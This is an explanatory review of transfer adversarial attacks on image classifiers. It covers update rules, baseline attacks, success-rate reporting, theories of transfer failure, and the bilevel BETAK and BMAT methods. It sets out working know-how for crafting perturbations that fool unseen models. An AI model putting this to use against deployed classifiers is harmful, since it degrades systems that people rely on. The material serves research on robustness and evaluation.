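# Bilevel optimisation for transfer attacks: crafting adversarial examples on a surrogate model

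## What are transfer attacks, and how is their success measured?

A transfer attack makes a machine-learning model err without any access to it. The attacker changes an image very slightly until their own model, called the surrogate model, misclassifies it. The changed image is called an adversarial example. The attacker then gives it to an unseen model, called the victim model, which quite often errs too. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

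Transfer has been known for about as long as adversarial examples in neural networks have been studied. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) cited an earlier finding by Szegedy and others that networks of different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. Goodfellow and his colleagues also measured how much weaker an attack becomes when it is transferred. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images crafted on it and 40.9% of those crafted on another network trained to resist such attacks.

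Much later work tries to recover that loss. Ordinary attacks optimise only the change to the image, while bilevel attacks also optimise the attack's starting point so that the finished image fools models other than the surrogate. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, BETAK (bilevel transfer attack), and *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) followed it with BMAT (bilevel-minimax adversarial transfer). Both methods use older attacks as components, so understanding their results requires knowing those attacks and how they are scored.

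### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim model, including its architecture, parameters, loss function, gradients and outputs. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most some of the outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests them under common settings, divides black-box attacks by what the victim returns. Score-based attacks query the victim and use its numerical outputs, decision-based attacks query it and use only the predicted label, and transfer attacks craft the image without querying the victim.

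An attacker who relies on queries must send the victim many near-copies of one image, which the victim's operator can log, limit or charge for. A transfer attacker sends the finished image once, but cannot check beforehand whether it works on the victim.

Older usage was a little looser. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe a transfer attacker who may know the rough architecture and training data but has no direct access to the target. They group transfer attacks with attacks that can evaluate the target on chosen inputs without seeing gradients. They treat transfer attacks as a weaker threat than white-box attacks, and their results support this. A network they trained to resist attacks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 64%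 against transfer attacks.

Under the threat model, the attacker may use any models they can inspect to craft an image, but a model used this way no longer counts as an unseen victim of that image. In the main BETAK results, Liu and colleagues list nine target models and mark two as known models that helped steer the attack, so only the results on the other seven measure transfer in the strict sense.

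An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it give a wrong label the attacker chose, which is much harder when the attacker cannot see the model.

### The optimisation problem and the update rule

Ordinary transfer attacks all start from the same problem, which involves only the surrogate:

maximise L(S(x + φ), y) over φ, subject to ‖φ‖∞ ≤ ε

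Here x is the clean image, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and y is its true label. The perturbation φ has one entry for each pixel value, and S(x + φ) is the output of the surrogate S on the perturbed image. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label. ‖φ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of φ, so the constraint means that no pixel value can change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The images within this budget form a box around x called the ε-ball. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of eight steps, about 3% of the range. Because the attacker optimises only φ, against one objective, this is a single-level attack.

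Attackers solve the problem approximately, by repeating one update K times:

φₖ₊₁ = Π( φₖ + α · sign( ∇L(S(x + φₖ), y) ) )

The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the perturbation, gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then clips each entry of φ to the range from −ε to ε. Ordinary attacks set the initial perturbation φ₀ to zero or to random noise. The perturbations φ₁ to φ_K are the iterates, and the attacker sends the image x + φ_K to the victim. For a targeted attack, the attacker can instead lower the loss computed for the chosen class.

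A two-pixel image illustrates the update. Let x = (0.6, 0.5), with true label A, and let the surrogate compute the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6, predicting A if s is positive and B if it is negative. The score is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the surrogate classifies the image correctly, but by a small margin. The logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) is 0.644, and its gradient with respect to the two pixels is about (−0.95, 0.475), which has signs (−1, +1).

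With a step size of 0.06 and a budget of 0.1, starting from zero, the first iterate is φ₁ = (−0.06, 0.06). It lies inside the box, so the projection does not change it. The perturbed image is (0.54, 0.56) and its score is 1.08 − 0.56 − 0.6 = −0.08. The surrogate now classifies the image as B, and the loss has risen to 0.734. A second step would move the perturbation to (−0.12, 0.12), which the projection clips to (−0.1, 0.1), for a score of −0.2. No perturbation within the budget can lower the score further, since the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

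Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign step is exact for logistic regression, the model in this example. They also explain that small changes do so much damage on real images because the images have many inputs. If a model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with n while the change to each pixel stays the same. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. Their logistic classifier had a 1.6% error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and a single sign step with a budget of 0.25 raised this to 99%. The step harms a different linear classifier only to the extent that its weights have the same signs, which is a simple example of why transfer can fail.

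### The attacks that recur as baselines

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of size ε from the clean image. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps with the update above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure, though Mądry and colleagues start it from random points in the ε-ball, and later papers use the names I-FGSM and PGD almost interchangeably. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better against the model it attacks. The conjecture covers only white-box attacks, not transfer to other models.

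MI-FGSM adds momentum. At each step, the attacker multiplies a running total of past gradients by a decay factor, adds the current gradient scaled to a fixed size, and moves along the sign of the total, so the direction changes less abruptly between steps. VMI-FGSM also adds variance tuning. The attacker averages the gradients at points sampled near the current image, then uses the difference between that average and the gradient at the image itself to correct the gradient before adding it to the running total. The sampling requires extra gradient computations at every step.

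Input transformations change the image on which the attacker computes the gradient and keep the update rule the same. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. Other methods shift the image, rescale its brightness values or mix in a little of another image. The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) adds noise to the image's frequency components and randomly scales them.

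Another family alters back-propagation, which computes gradients backwards through the surrogate's layers. The skip gradient method (SGM) gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the shortcut connections in residual networks, which run around each block of layers. LinBP passes gradients through ReLU units as though they were linear, whereas ordinary back-propagation cuts off the gradient for every negative input. BPA restores the same lost gradient by replacing the ReLU derivative with that of a smooth function, and treats max-pooling layers similarly.

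An ensemble attack optimises one perturbation against several known models at once by averaging their predicted probabilities, raw outputs or losses. If the attacker has only one network, some methods create variants of it. Ghost networks apply random dropout and perturb the skip connections, while MBA (the "more Bayesian" attack) fine-tunes the network and samples several versions of its weights.

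Wang and colleagues ran all of these with a budget of 16/255 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. The table gives their success rates, in per cent, on the surrogate, on the convolutional network Inception-v3, and on Swin, a vision transformer with a very different design. The surrogate is the residual network ResNet-50, except in the last row, where the attacker uses four convolutional networks. DIM, SGM, LinBP, BPA and the ensemble run on top of MI-FGSM.

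| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception-v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 32.8 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 57.3 | 53.5 |
| DIM | 98.7 | 57.1 | 45.3 |
| SGM | 100.0 | 45.9 | 41.9 |
| LinBP | 100.0 | 47.5 | 37.2 |
| BPA | 96.2 | 84.9 | 65.3 |
| Ensemble of four | 99.4 | 99.5 (also a surrogate) | 65.3 |

I-FGSM doubles FGSM's success on the surrogate but does worse than FGSM on both unseen models. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and an average that includes it can mislead. The 27.7% average that Wang and colleagues give for I-FGSM covers thirteen models, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. The average over the other twelve is 21.7%.

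### Success rates, gains and segmentation scores

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. If the victim mislabels 374 of 1,000 altered images, the rate is 37.4%. For a targeted attack, only images that the victim assigns to the attacker's chosen class count.

Under this definition, a victim that would have mislabelled the clean image anyway also adds to the untargeted rate. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their BETAK tests by using 5,000 images that the victim models classify correctly, drawn from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tests by Wang and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet-style images include a model hardened by adversarial training, against which FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM score 40.0%, 39.7%, 40.6% and 41.9%. These attacks differ so much in strength that their scores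 should differ more, and they are most likely this close because the hardened model mislabels a large share of the images even without an attack.

Improvements in success rate can be reported in percentage points or relative to the baseline. If a new method raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, the gain is 10 percentage points, but the relative gain, which divides the increase by the baseline, is 50%. Papers often report the relative figure without labelling it as such. The BETAK paper's headline result is a 53.41% increase against one robustly trained victim, which corresponds to a rise from 18.20% to 27.92%, or 9.72 points, in the results table of Liu and colleagues.

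The average improvement over several victims also depends on how it is computed. In the BMAT paper, Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.45% over PGD with 40 steps. Averaging the separate relative gains for the ten victims reproduces that number. The average success rate rises from 13.7% to 18.6%, which is 4.9 points and a relative gain of about 36%. Averaging relative gains gives more weight to improvements on victims with very low baselines. For example, one victim's rate rises by only about three points, from 4.90% to 8.02%, but this counts as a 64% gain in the average.

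Some tests use semantic segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, sky and so on. The usual score is mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). For each class, one divides the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labelling assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If the true road covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80 pixels as road, 60 of them correctly, the union is 120 pixels and the score for road is 60/120 = 0.5. The mIoU is the mean over all classes, usually given out of 100, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

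The BMAT tests on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, show how much such a score can depend on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues report an mIoU of 77.10 for the segmentation network UPerNet on clean images. PGD images crafted on FCN, another convolutional network, lower it to 3.74, while those crafted on the transformer Segformer lower it to 32.61.

Success rates for classifiers also depend on the test settings. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, MI-FGSM reaches 37.4% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which use 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. It reaches 26.20% in the untargeted BETAK tests by Liu and colleagues, which use 5,000 images and a budget of 8/255. Because the budget and image set both differ, we cannot attribute the whole gap to either one. Whether the attack must produce a chosen class matters even more. In the BETAK tests, plain PGD makes Inception-v3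 misclassify 16.34% of images at 8/255, but at twice that budget it moves only 0.54% into a chosen class.

Running a plain attack for more steps does not reliably raise its success rate. In the BMAT tests, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 40 raised its success rate on the victim model SENet from 16.84% to 19.10%, but lowered it on an ensemble-trained Inception-v3 from 10.34% to 9.32%. Targeted attacks usually run for far more steps, and Wang and colleagues use 300.

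Two papers that appear to run the same test can also differ in smaller ways. Wang and colleagues warn that recent pretrained weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the older ones, so two papers that both name ResNet-50 may have attacked models with different weights. They also note that several studies test adversarial examples without rounding the pixel values. A real attacker has to save the image to a file, which rounds them, so they recommend saving it before measuring transfer.

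## Why do examples crafted on one surrogate model often fail on others?

An attacker can nearly always fool a network they have full access to, but the same images fail on most other networks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, on almost every image, but fools ViT, a vision transformer, on only 7.5%. Single-step FGSM is far weaker on ResNet-50, yet it beats I-FGSM on all seven of the other standard networks and all five defended models. Its average success rate across these twelve models is 28.7%, compared with 21.7% for I-FGSM.

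Part of this gap may come from the size of the change. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget of 16/255. I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign at all ten steps. Otherwise it ends closer to its clean value, and a smaller change tends to cause fewer errors in any model.

### Extra steps add little

A cleaner test keeps the attack fixed and varies only the number of steps. In the BMAT paper, Liu and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-50 for 10, 20 and 40 steps and tested the resulting examples on ten victim models. Three of the victims are convolutional networks hardened with adversarial examples from several other models. The table gives the average success rate for each group, in per cent.

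| Victims | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard convolutional networks | 20.1 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Three hardened convolutional networks | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Three transformers | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| All ten | 13.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 |

Quadrupling the computation adds about a third of a point. Fan, Li and colleagues found a similar result with other attacks in *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), where doubling the steps from 10 to 20 changed success rates by less than 1%.

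Liu and colleagues reasonably interpret their figures as a sign that over-optimising on the surrogate does not help transfer. But a plateau is weaker evidence of overfitting than a decline, because a model that overfits its training data usually gets worse on new data as training continues. Here, only the hardened networks show anything like that decline.

Their segmentation tests on Cityscapes give a clearer example. CosPGD, an attack designed for models that label every pixel, lowers the mIoU of its surrogate, a DeepLabv3 network, to 0.64, against 0.81 for PGD. Yet it does less damage than PGD on all nine other networks. On one version of PSPNet, for example, it leaves an mIoU of 14.75, against 11.43 for PGD. When the surrogate is the transformer Segformer, though, CosPGD is slightly stronger than PGD on the surrogate and on eight of the nine others. Optimising harder on the surrogate can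 therefore reduce transfer, but does not always do so.

### Overfitting to one model

The usual explanation compares crafting an adversarial example to training a model. Training fits a model to some data, with the aim of low error on new data. In the same way, an attacker fits an image to some models, with the aim of high loss on new models. Fan and colleagues trace most methods for improving transfer back to this analogy. Admix blends a little of another image into the input, an idea taken from Mixup, which blends images during training.

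*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalises the analogy by treating every model, surrogate or victim, as a random draw from one distribution over model parameters. For a perturbed image z, the population risk L_P(z) is the average loss over the whole distribution, and the empirical risk L_E(z) is the average loss over the attacker's N surrogates. If z* is the image within the perturbation budget that has the highest population risk, the transferability error of z is L_P(z*) − L_P(z), the gap between the highest average loss the attacker could have achieved and the average loss z achieves.

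The attacker cannot compute L_P and maximises L_E instead. To see what this costs, one can split the error into three differences:

L_P(z*) − L_P(z) = [L_P(z*) − L_E(z*)] + [L_E(z*) − L_E(z)] + [L_E(z) − L_P(z)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because z has the highest empirical risk of any image within the budget. Each outer bracket is at most the largest gap between the two risks on any image. The transferability error is therefore at most twice that gap, so an attack transfers well if the average loss on the surrogates is close to the average loss on models in general.

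With one surrogate, nothing forces the two to agree. Yao and colleagues measure the freedom this leaves with a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory:

R_N = E[ max over z of (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ · ℓᵢ(z) ]

Here ℓᵢ(z) is the loss of surrogate i on image z, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The quantity is large if, when the surrogates are split at random into two groups, some image can raise the loss on one group while keeping it low on the other. With a single surrogate, it equals half the difference between the highest and lowest loss that any image can reach. For simple layered networks, Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit proportional to 1/√N, so the limit for four surrogates is half the limit for one. The limit also grows with the size of the networks' weights. They therefore advise using more surrogates, more varied ones, and simpler ones where the attack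 overfits.

They also split the transferability error the way statisticians split prediction error into bias and variance. For squared loss, the population risk of an image equals (f̄ − y)² + Var(f), where y is the true label, f̄ is the average output over all models and Var(f) is the spread of their outputs. They call the squared term vulnerability and the spread diversity. Raising either lowers the transferability error, but an attacker cannot maximise both at once.

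However, the decomposition applies to loss, not to success rate. Suppose the true label is +1 and a negative output counts as an error. If every model outputs −1, the average loss is 4 and the image fools all of them. If half the models output −3 and the other half +1, the mean output is still −1, but the variance is 4 and the average loss rises to 8. The image that fools only half of the models is therefore more transferable under this definition than the one that fools them all.

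The ensemble results fit the theory reasonably well. Wang and colleagues used MI-FGSM to craft examples on ResNet-50 alone and on four convolutional networks together. Using four networks raised the success rate on two transformers, from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 26.2% to 67.5% on Visformer. On an adversarially trained network, the rate rose only from 40.6% to 43.4%. Yao and colleagues assume that surrogates and victims come from the same distribution, and four ordinary convolutional networks poorly represent adversarially trained ones.

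### Gradients that point in different directions

The most direct candidate for what differs between the models is the gradient, since the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient and the victim's may be different. Describing the failure as overfitting does not identify what differs.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the attack perturbs the image (0.6, 0.5) by (−0.1, +0.1), which lowers the surrogate's score, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6, from 0.1 to −0.2 and causes an error. Consider two victims that also give the clean image a score of 0.1. The first computes x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, and the attack lowers its score to −0.2 as well. The second computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5, and the attack raises its score to 0.2, further from an error. The cosine similarity between the surrogate's weights and the victim's is 0.8 for the first victim and 0 for the second.

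Yang and colleagues gave this idea a formal bound in 2021, which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates. It places an upper limit on the probability that an untargeted attack transfers between two models. The limit has this denominator:

ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + c)/2)) − βε²

Here ℓ_min is a minimum loss, B limits the size of the models' gradients, β measures how quickly those gradients change, and c is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients. A lower c increases the denominator and so lowers the limit on transfer. If ℓ_min = 1, εB = 0.3 and βε² = 0.1, the denominator is 0.30 for identical gradient directions and 0.39 for perpendicular ones. This lowers the limit by about 23%, a modest effect for so large a difference in direction. The bound holds only for small budgets, and because it is an upper limit, it does not guarantee transfer between models with similar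 gradients.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) compares attacks with and without the random resizing of DIM on 500 ImageNet images. Resizing moves the gradient of an ordinarily trained surrogate towards directions that transfer, and moves the gradient of a robustly trained surrogate away from them. On all eight pairs of source and target, the average alignment along the attack's path rose or fell together with the success rate. For individual images, whether resizing changed the outcome was only weakly associated with alignment along the path (0.22) and had almost no relation to alignment at the clean image (0.02). Alignment therefore explains the direction of the overall effect much better than the outcome for a single image.

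Some of the mismatch may be noise. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which concerns attacks on multimodal language models, describes the surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a part that other models share and a part specific to the surrogate. The specific part lies mostly in high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. The sign step amplifies this noise at every iteration, because it moves a pixel with a tiny, noisy gradient as far as a pixel with a large one.

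Two attacks tested by Wang and colleagues allow a rough check. I-FGS²M takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, which undoes some of the damage done by the sign function. Its success rate averages 25.6% on the twelve unseen models, four percentage points above I-FGSM. TIM smooths the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which removes high frequencies, but is otherwise the same as MI-FGSM. The smoothing lowers success on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0% and barely changes it on Inception-v3. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model, it raises success from 13.3% to 32.3%. Removing fine detail helps against defences that would have removed it anyway, but it does not improve transfer in general.

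### Sharp peaks and flat plateaus

Another explanation is that the finished example sits on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss. If the victim's loss surface has a similar shape but is slightly shifted, the same example may have a much lower loss on the victim, while an example on a broad plateau of high loss would still have a high loss.

Fan and colleagues trace the idea to work on training, where Foret and others found that models whose loss changes little when their weights shift slightly tend to do better on new data. That finding is in dispute. Dinh and others constructed networks with sharp minima that generalise well, and Andriushchenko and others found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation in large networks. Attack designers still adopted flatness, for instance in RAP, a min-max method.

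The bound that Fan and colleagues derive speaks against treating flatness as sufficient. They define D(x) as the victim's loss on x minus the surrogate's, so that D(x + φ) is the loss that the example gains or sheds in transfer. For small perturbations they prove that the average of D(x + φ)² is at most the sum of these parts:

- E[ D(x)² + C‖φ‖² · ‖∇D(x)‖² ], the difference between the models on the clean image;
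- (1 + C) · E[ ‖φ‖² · ‖∇ log S(x + φ)‖² ], which grows with the slope of the surrogate at the adversarial example;
- 2 · E[ ‖φ‖² · Σᵢ |∂²ᵢ log S(x + φ)| ], which grows with the surrogate's curvature there.

Attacks that penalise the gradient at the example to find flat regions control the slope there but not the curvature. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with sin(x²). Its slope is zero at both x = 0 and x ≈ 1.25, but its second derivative is 2 at the first point and about −6.3 at the second.

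Fan and colleagues' conclusion that flatness does not guarantee transfer depends partly on how flatness is defined. If it means both a small slope and little curvature, then both parts of the bound that the attacker can influence measure flatness. TPA, the attack they build from the theory, penalises the average gradient over a neighbourhood of the example, which amounts to seeking a wide flat region. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) defends flatness in a similar way. It replaces the slope at a point with a "dual-order" measure, and uses a result from domain generalisation theory to link that measure to the gap between source and target loss. The two papers differ more in emphasis than in substance, since both hold that the slope at the example is not a sufficient guide to transfer.

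The first part of the bound is harder to accept. Fan and colleagues argue that it is usually small, because both models classify the clean image correctly and models with similar outputs have similar gradients. They infer that a good surrogate need only agree with the victim on natural images, whatever its architecture or training data. But similar outputs do not guarantee similar gradients. In the two-pixel example, all three models give the clean image the same score, yet one victim's gradient is perpendicular to the surrogate's. The bound also requires φ to be small, which is hard to satisfy at ordinary perturbation budgets. Changing every channel value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 gives ‖φ‖² of about 593. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting a success rate.

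Wang and colleagues' tests include several attacks that bear on the flatness claim. The averages below, in per cent, leave out the surrogate, ResNet-50.

| Attack | What it does | ViT | Average of 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | adds momentum | 14.5 | 33.1 |
| GNP | penalises the size of the gradient | 16.9 | 38.9 |
| GRA | corrects the gradient with an average over nearby images | 46.3 | 65.4 |
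| PGN | seeks flat regions using approximate curvature | 50.1 | 68.2 |

Fan and colleagues would predict the small gain from GNP and the large one from PGN. However, GRA comes close to PGN without any explicit penalty on slope or curvature. Most of PGN's advantage may therefore come from using gradients at many points around the example, which smooths out features specific to one point on one surrogate.

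Fan and colleagues report high success rates for TPA, including 93.5% from ResNet-50 to ViT, but their tests are more favourable to attacks in general than Wang and colleagues' are. On the same pair of architectures and at the same budget, MI-FGSM reaches 43.1% in Fan and colleagues' table and 14.5% in Wang and colleagues'. Fan and colleagues ran 20 steps where Wang and colleagues ran 10, but they report that this changes the rate by less than a point, so most of the difference must come from the models' weights or the images.

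### Shared features and the surrogate's training

If two networks rely on the same features of an image, a perturbation that destroys those features should fool both. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports that early researchers linked transfer to perturbations that align with a model's weights, and that others found similar perturbations across related architectures.

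The similarity between two models depends on more than their architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer varies strongly with the pairing of source and target. A shared backbone, the pretrained network underneath the detector, mattered most for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for another. The paper suggests that each attack probes different common weaknesses, although its analysis does not measure gradients or internal representations. A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the surrogate is badly matched to the victim, not that the victim is robust.

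The surrogate's training also affects transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared normally trained networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from perturbed images to resist attacks. They built a collection of 36 architectures in both versions and tested transfer from eight small surrogates to sixteen larger targets. They crafted the images with MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. They then measured the targets' accuracy on 2,000 images, where lower accuracy means better transfer.

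Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy against adversarial examples from standard surrogates and 13.2% against those from adversarially trained surrogates. Standard targets kept 32.9% and 26.6% respectively. Adversarially trained surrogates therefore have a large advantage against adversarially trained targets but only a small one against standard targets. Awad and colleagues also compare the 13.2% with the 32.9%, but those figures come from different targets, and adversarially trained networks usually have lower accuracy on clean images.

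Their explanation is that adversarial training leads different networks to learn similar robust features, which become a shared weakness. They support this with attribution maps for the two versions of a DenseNet. These maps show the pixels that most influence a prediction. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, but the maps alone do not establish the cause.

In the BMAT paper, Liu and colleagues also test another kind of retrained surrogate, DRA, which is fine-tuned so that its gradients follow the distribution of the images. PGD's average success rate over the ten victims is 20.5% with the DRA surrogate, against 13.4% with the ordinary ResNet-50. The gain comes mostly from the three hardened networks, where the average rises from 8.4% to 22.9%. Success falls slightly on SENet and on the transformers Visformer and Swin. Since the attack is plain PGD in each case, the surrogate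 must account for both the gain and the losses.

### Must a single-level attack transfer poorly?

In the BETAK paper, Liu and colleagues give a more basic reason for poor transfer. An ordinary attack maximises L(S(x + φ), y), the loss on the surrogate S. The attacker actually wants to maximise the average loss over the victims V₁ to V_N:

(1/N) Σₙ L(Vₙ(x + φ_K), y)

The first objective does not include any victim model. It therefore ranks two perturbations equally if they produce the same surrogate loss, even when one fools ten victims and the other fools none. Liu and colleagues conclude that this omission has significantly limited how well single-level attacks generalise.

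Plain iterative attacks transfer poorly. I-FGSM has an average success rate of 21.7% on the unseen models in Wang and colleagues' tests, and PGD stays near 14% in the BMAT tests however long it runs. Some other single-level attacks transfer much better. GRA, which also optimises only the perturbation and uses only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, averages 65.4% on Wang and colleagues' unseen models. OPS, which averages over many random transformations and perturbations of the image, reaches 90.4% on the unseen models. These attacks are still single-level, but they compute many more gradients per step than I-FGSM, so the comparison with it is not like-for-like.

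The baselines in the BETAK paper support the same conclusion. On the seven victim models not used to steer BETAK, plain PGD averages 18.4%. VMI-FGSM combined with BPA, which restores gradients lost in back-propagation, averages 54.0%, again with a single objective on a single surrogate.

The pessimistic view has more support for targeted attacks. In Fan and colleagues' targeted tests, MI-FGSM moves 4.2% of images into the chosen class on DenseNet-121 and none on ViT. Wang and colleagues found that L2T, which learns the best combination of image transformations at each step, reaches 84.3% targeted success on Swin but 0.2% on an adversarially trained network. OPS reaches 24.8% on Swin and 45.2% on the adversarially trained network. So optimising a single objective does not prevent even targeted attacks from transferring, but success on ordinary networks may not carry over to adversarially trained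 ones.

These methods work because they indirectly optimise for the victims' loss. Transformations average the loss over altered copies of the image, so the perturbation has to remain effective when a model processes its input differently. Momentum doesn't change the objective, but it keeps the attack from following every local quirk of the surrogate. Ensembles come closest to the stated goal because they optimise the formula above with known models in place of the victims.

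BETAK also cannot compute gradients on the real victims, so it uses pseudo-victim models, which the attacker can inspect. An ensemble attack uses the gradients of its extra models to update the perturbation directly at every step, whereas BETAK's bilevel approach updates the perturbation using only the surrogate, then uses the pseudo-victims to evaluate the result and adjust the point from which the attack starts.

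## What does a bilevel transfer attack optimise, and how is its gradient computed?

To improve an attack's starting point, the attacker needs to know how a small change to it would alter the finished perturbation, and how the altered perturbation would affect other models. BETAK and BMAT both get this from a gradient that runs backwards through the attack, but they compute it differently.

### One optimisation problem inside another

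Bilevel optimisation solves an upper problem whose value depends on the solution of a lower problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Iterative Trajectory for Bilevel Optimization*, describe it as a game in which a leader makes a choice and a follower responds. Two of them also developed BETAK. With λ for the leader's choice and w for the response, the general form is:

minimise F(λ, w) over λ, where w minimises f(λ, w) for that λ

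A familiar case is tuning a hyperparameter, which is a setting that training itself does not adjust. Suppose a model has a single weight w. The training data favour w = 3, separate validation data favour w = 2, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights:

f(λ, w) = ½(w − 3)² + ½λw²

F(w) = ½(w − 2)²

For any λ, training ends at w* = 3/(1 + λ). Without a penalty (λ = 0), the weight is 3 and the validation loss F is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the weight is 2 and the loss is zero. Finding this λ by gradient descent requires the derivative of F with respect to λ, called the hypergradient. By the chain rule, it equals (w* − 2) × dw*/dλ. At λ = 0 this is 1 × (−3) = −3, so slightly increasing the penalty would lower the validation loss. If λ also appeared directly in F, the hypergradient would have an additional term.

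Some forms of meta-learning have the same structure as a bilevel transfer attack, except that the upper variable is a network's starting weights instead of a perturbation. The lower problem trains the network from those weights on a small task, and the upper objective measures the trained network's error on new examples.

If f has several minimisers for the same λ, the definition doesn't specify which one to use. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues adopt the optimistic convention, which picks the minimiser with the lowest F. For a transfer attack, this would mean finding all the perturbations that harm the surrogate most and choosing the one that most harms other models.

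### BETAK's two objectives

In the lower problem, BETAK attacks the surrogate S from the initial perturbation δ. In the upper problem, it chooses δ so that the result also raises the loss of the pseudo-victim models V₁ to V_N:

lower: φ*(δ) minimises f(φ) = −L(S(x + φ), y), starting from φ = δ

upper: choose δ to minimise F(φ*(δ)) = −(1/N) Σₙ L(Vₙ(x + φ*(δ)), y)

Both δ and φ must stay within the perturbation budget. The minus signs turn the attacker's goal of raising a loss into a minimisation. Liu and colleagues use Inception-v3 and IncRes-v2 as pseudo-victims in their main tests because these networks appeared earlier than the others.

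Neither objective contains δ as a term, so δ affects F only by setting where the search for a minimiser of f begins. If f had only one minimiser and the attack always reached it, every δ would give the same F. The start can matter only because the attack stops after K steps, or because it can end at different minimisers. In practice, BETAK therefore minimises F(φ_K(δ)), where φ_K(δ) is the result of K steps from δ. The BMAT paper (Liu et al.) explicitly defines φ*(δ) as a finite-step response, not an exact global minimiser.

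The 2023 paper has a related structure. Its method learns the starting point of the lower-level problem as an auxiliary variable, alongside an upper-level variable such as λ. BETAK learns only the starting point and has no counterpart to λ.

### Differentiating through the attack

Leaving out the projection for now, the lower-level attack is:

φ₀ = δ

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − α∇f(φₖ)

Since f is the negative of the surrogate's loss, each step raises that loss. A small change to φₖ passes into φₖ₊₁ in two ways. It shifts the point directly, and it changes the gradient that the attacker computes there. If Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of f at φₖ and I is the identity matrix, the combined effect is to multiply the change by I − αHₖ. Over K steps these factors accumulate:

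∂φ_K/∂δ = (I − αH_{K−1}) ··· (I − αH₁)(I − αH₀)

The chain rule then gives the hypergradient. Each Hₖ is symmetric, so transposing the product only reverses its order:

∇_δ F = (I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) ··· (I − αH_{K−1}) ∇F(φ_K)

The last term, ∇F(φ_K), is the gradient of the pseudo-victims' objective at the final perturbation. Multiplying it by each factor in turn takes it back one step, until it is the gradient with respect to the starting point. This method is called unrolling.

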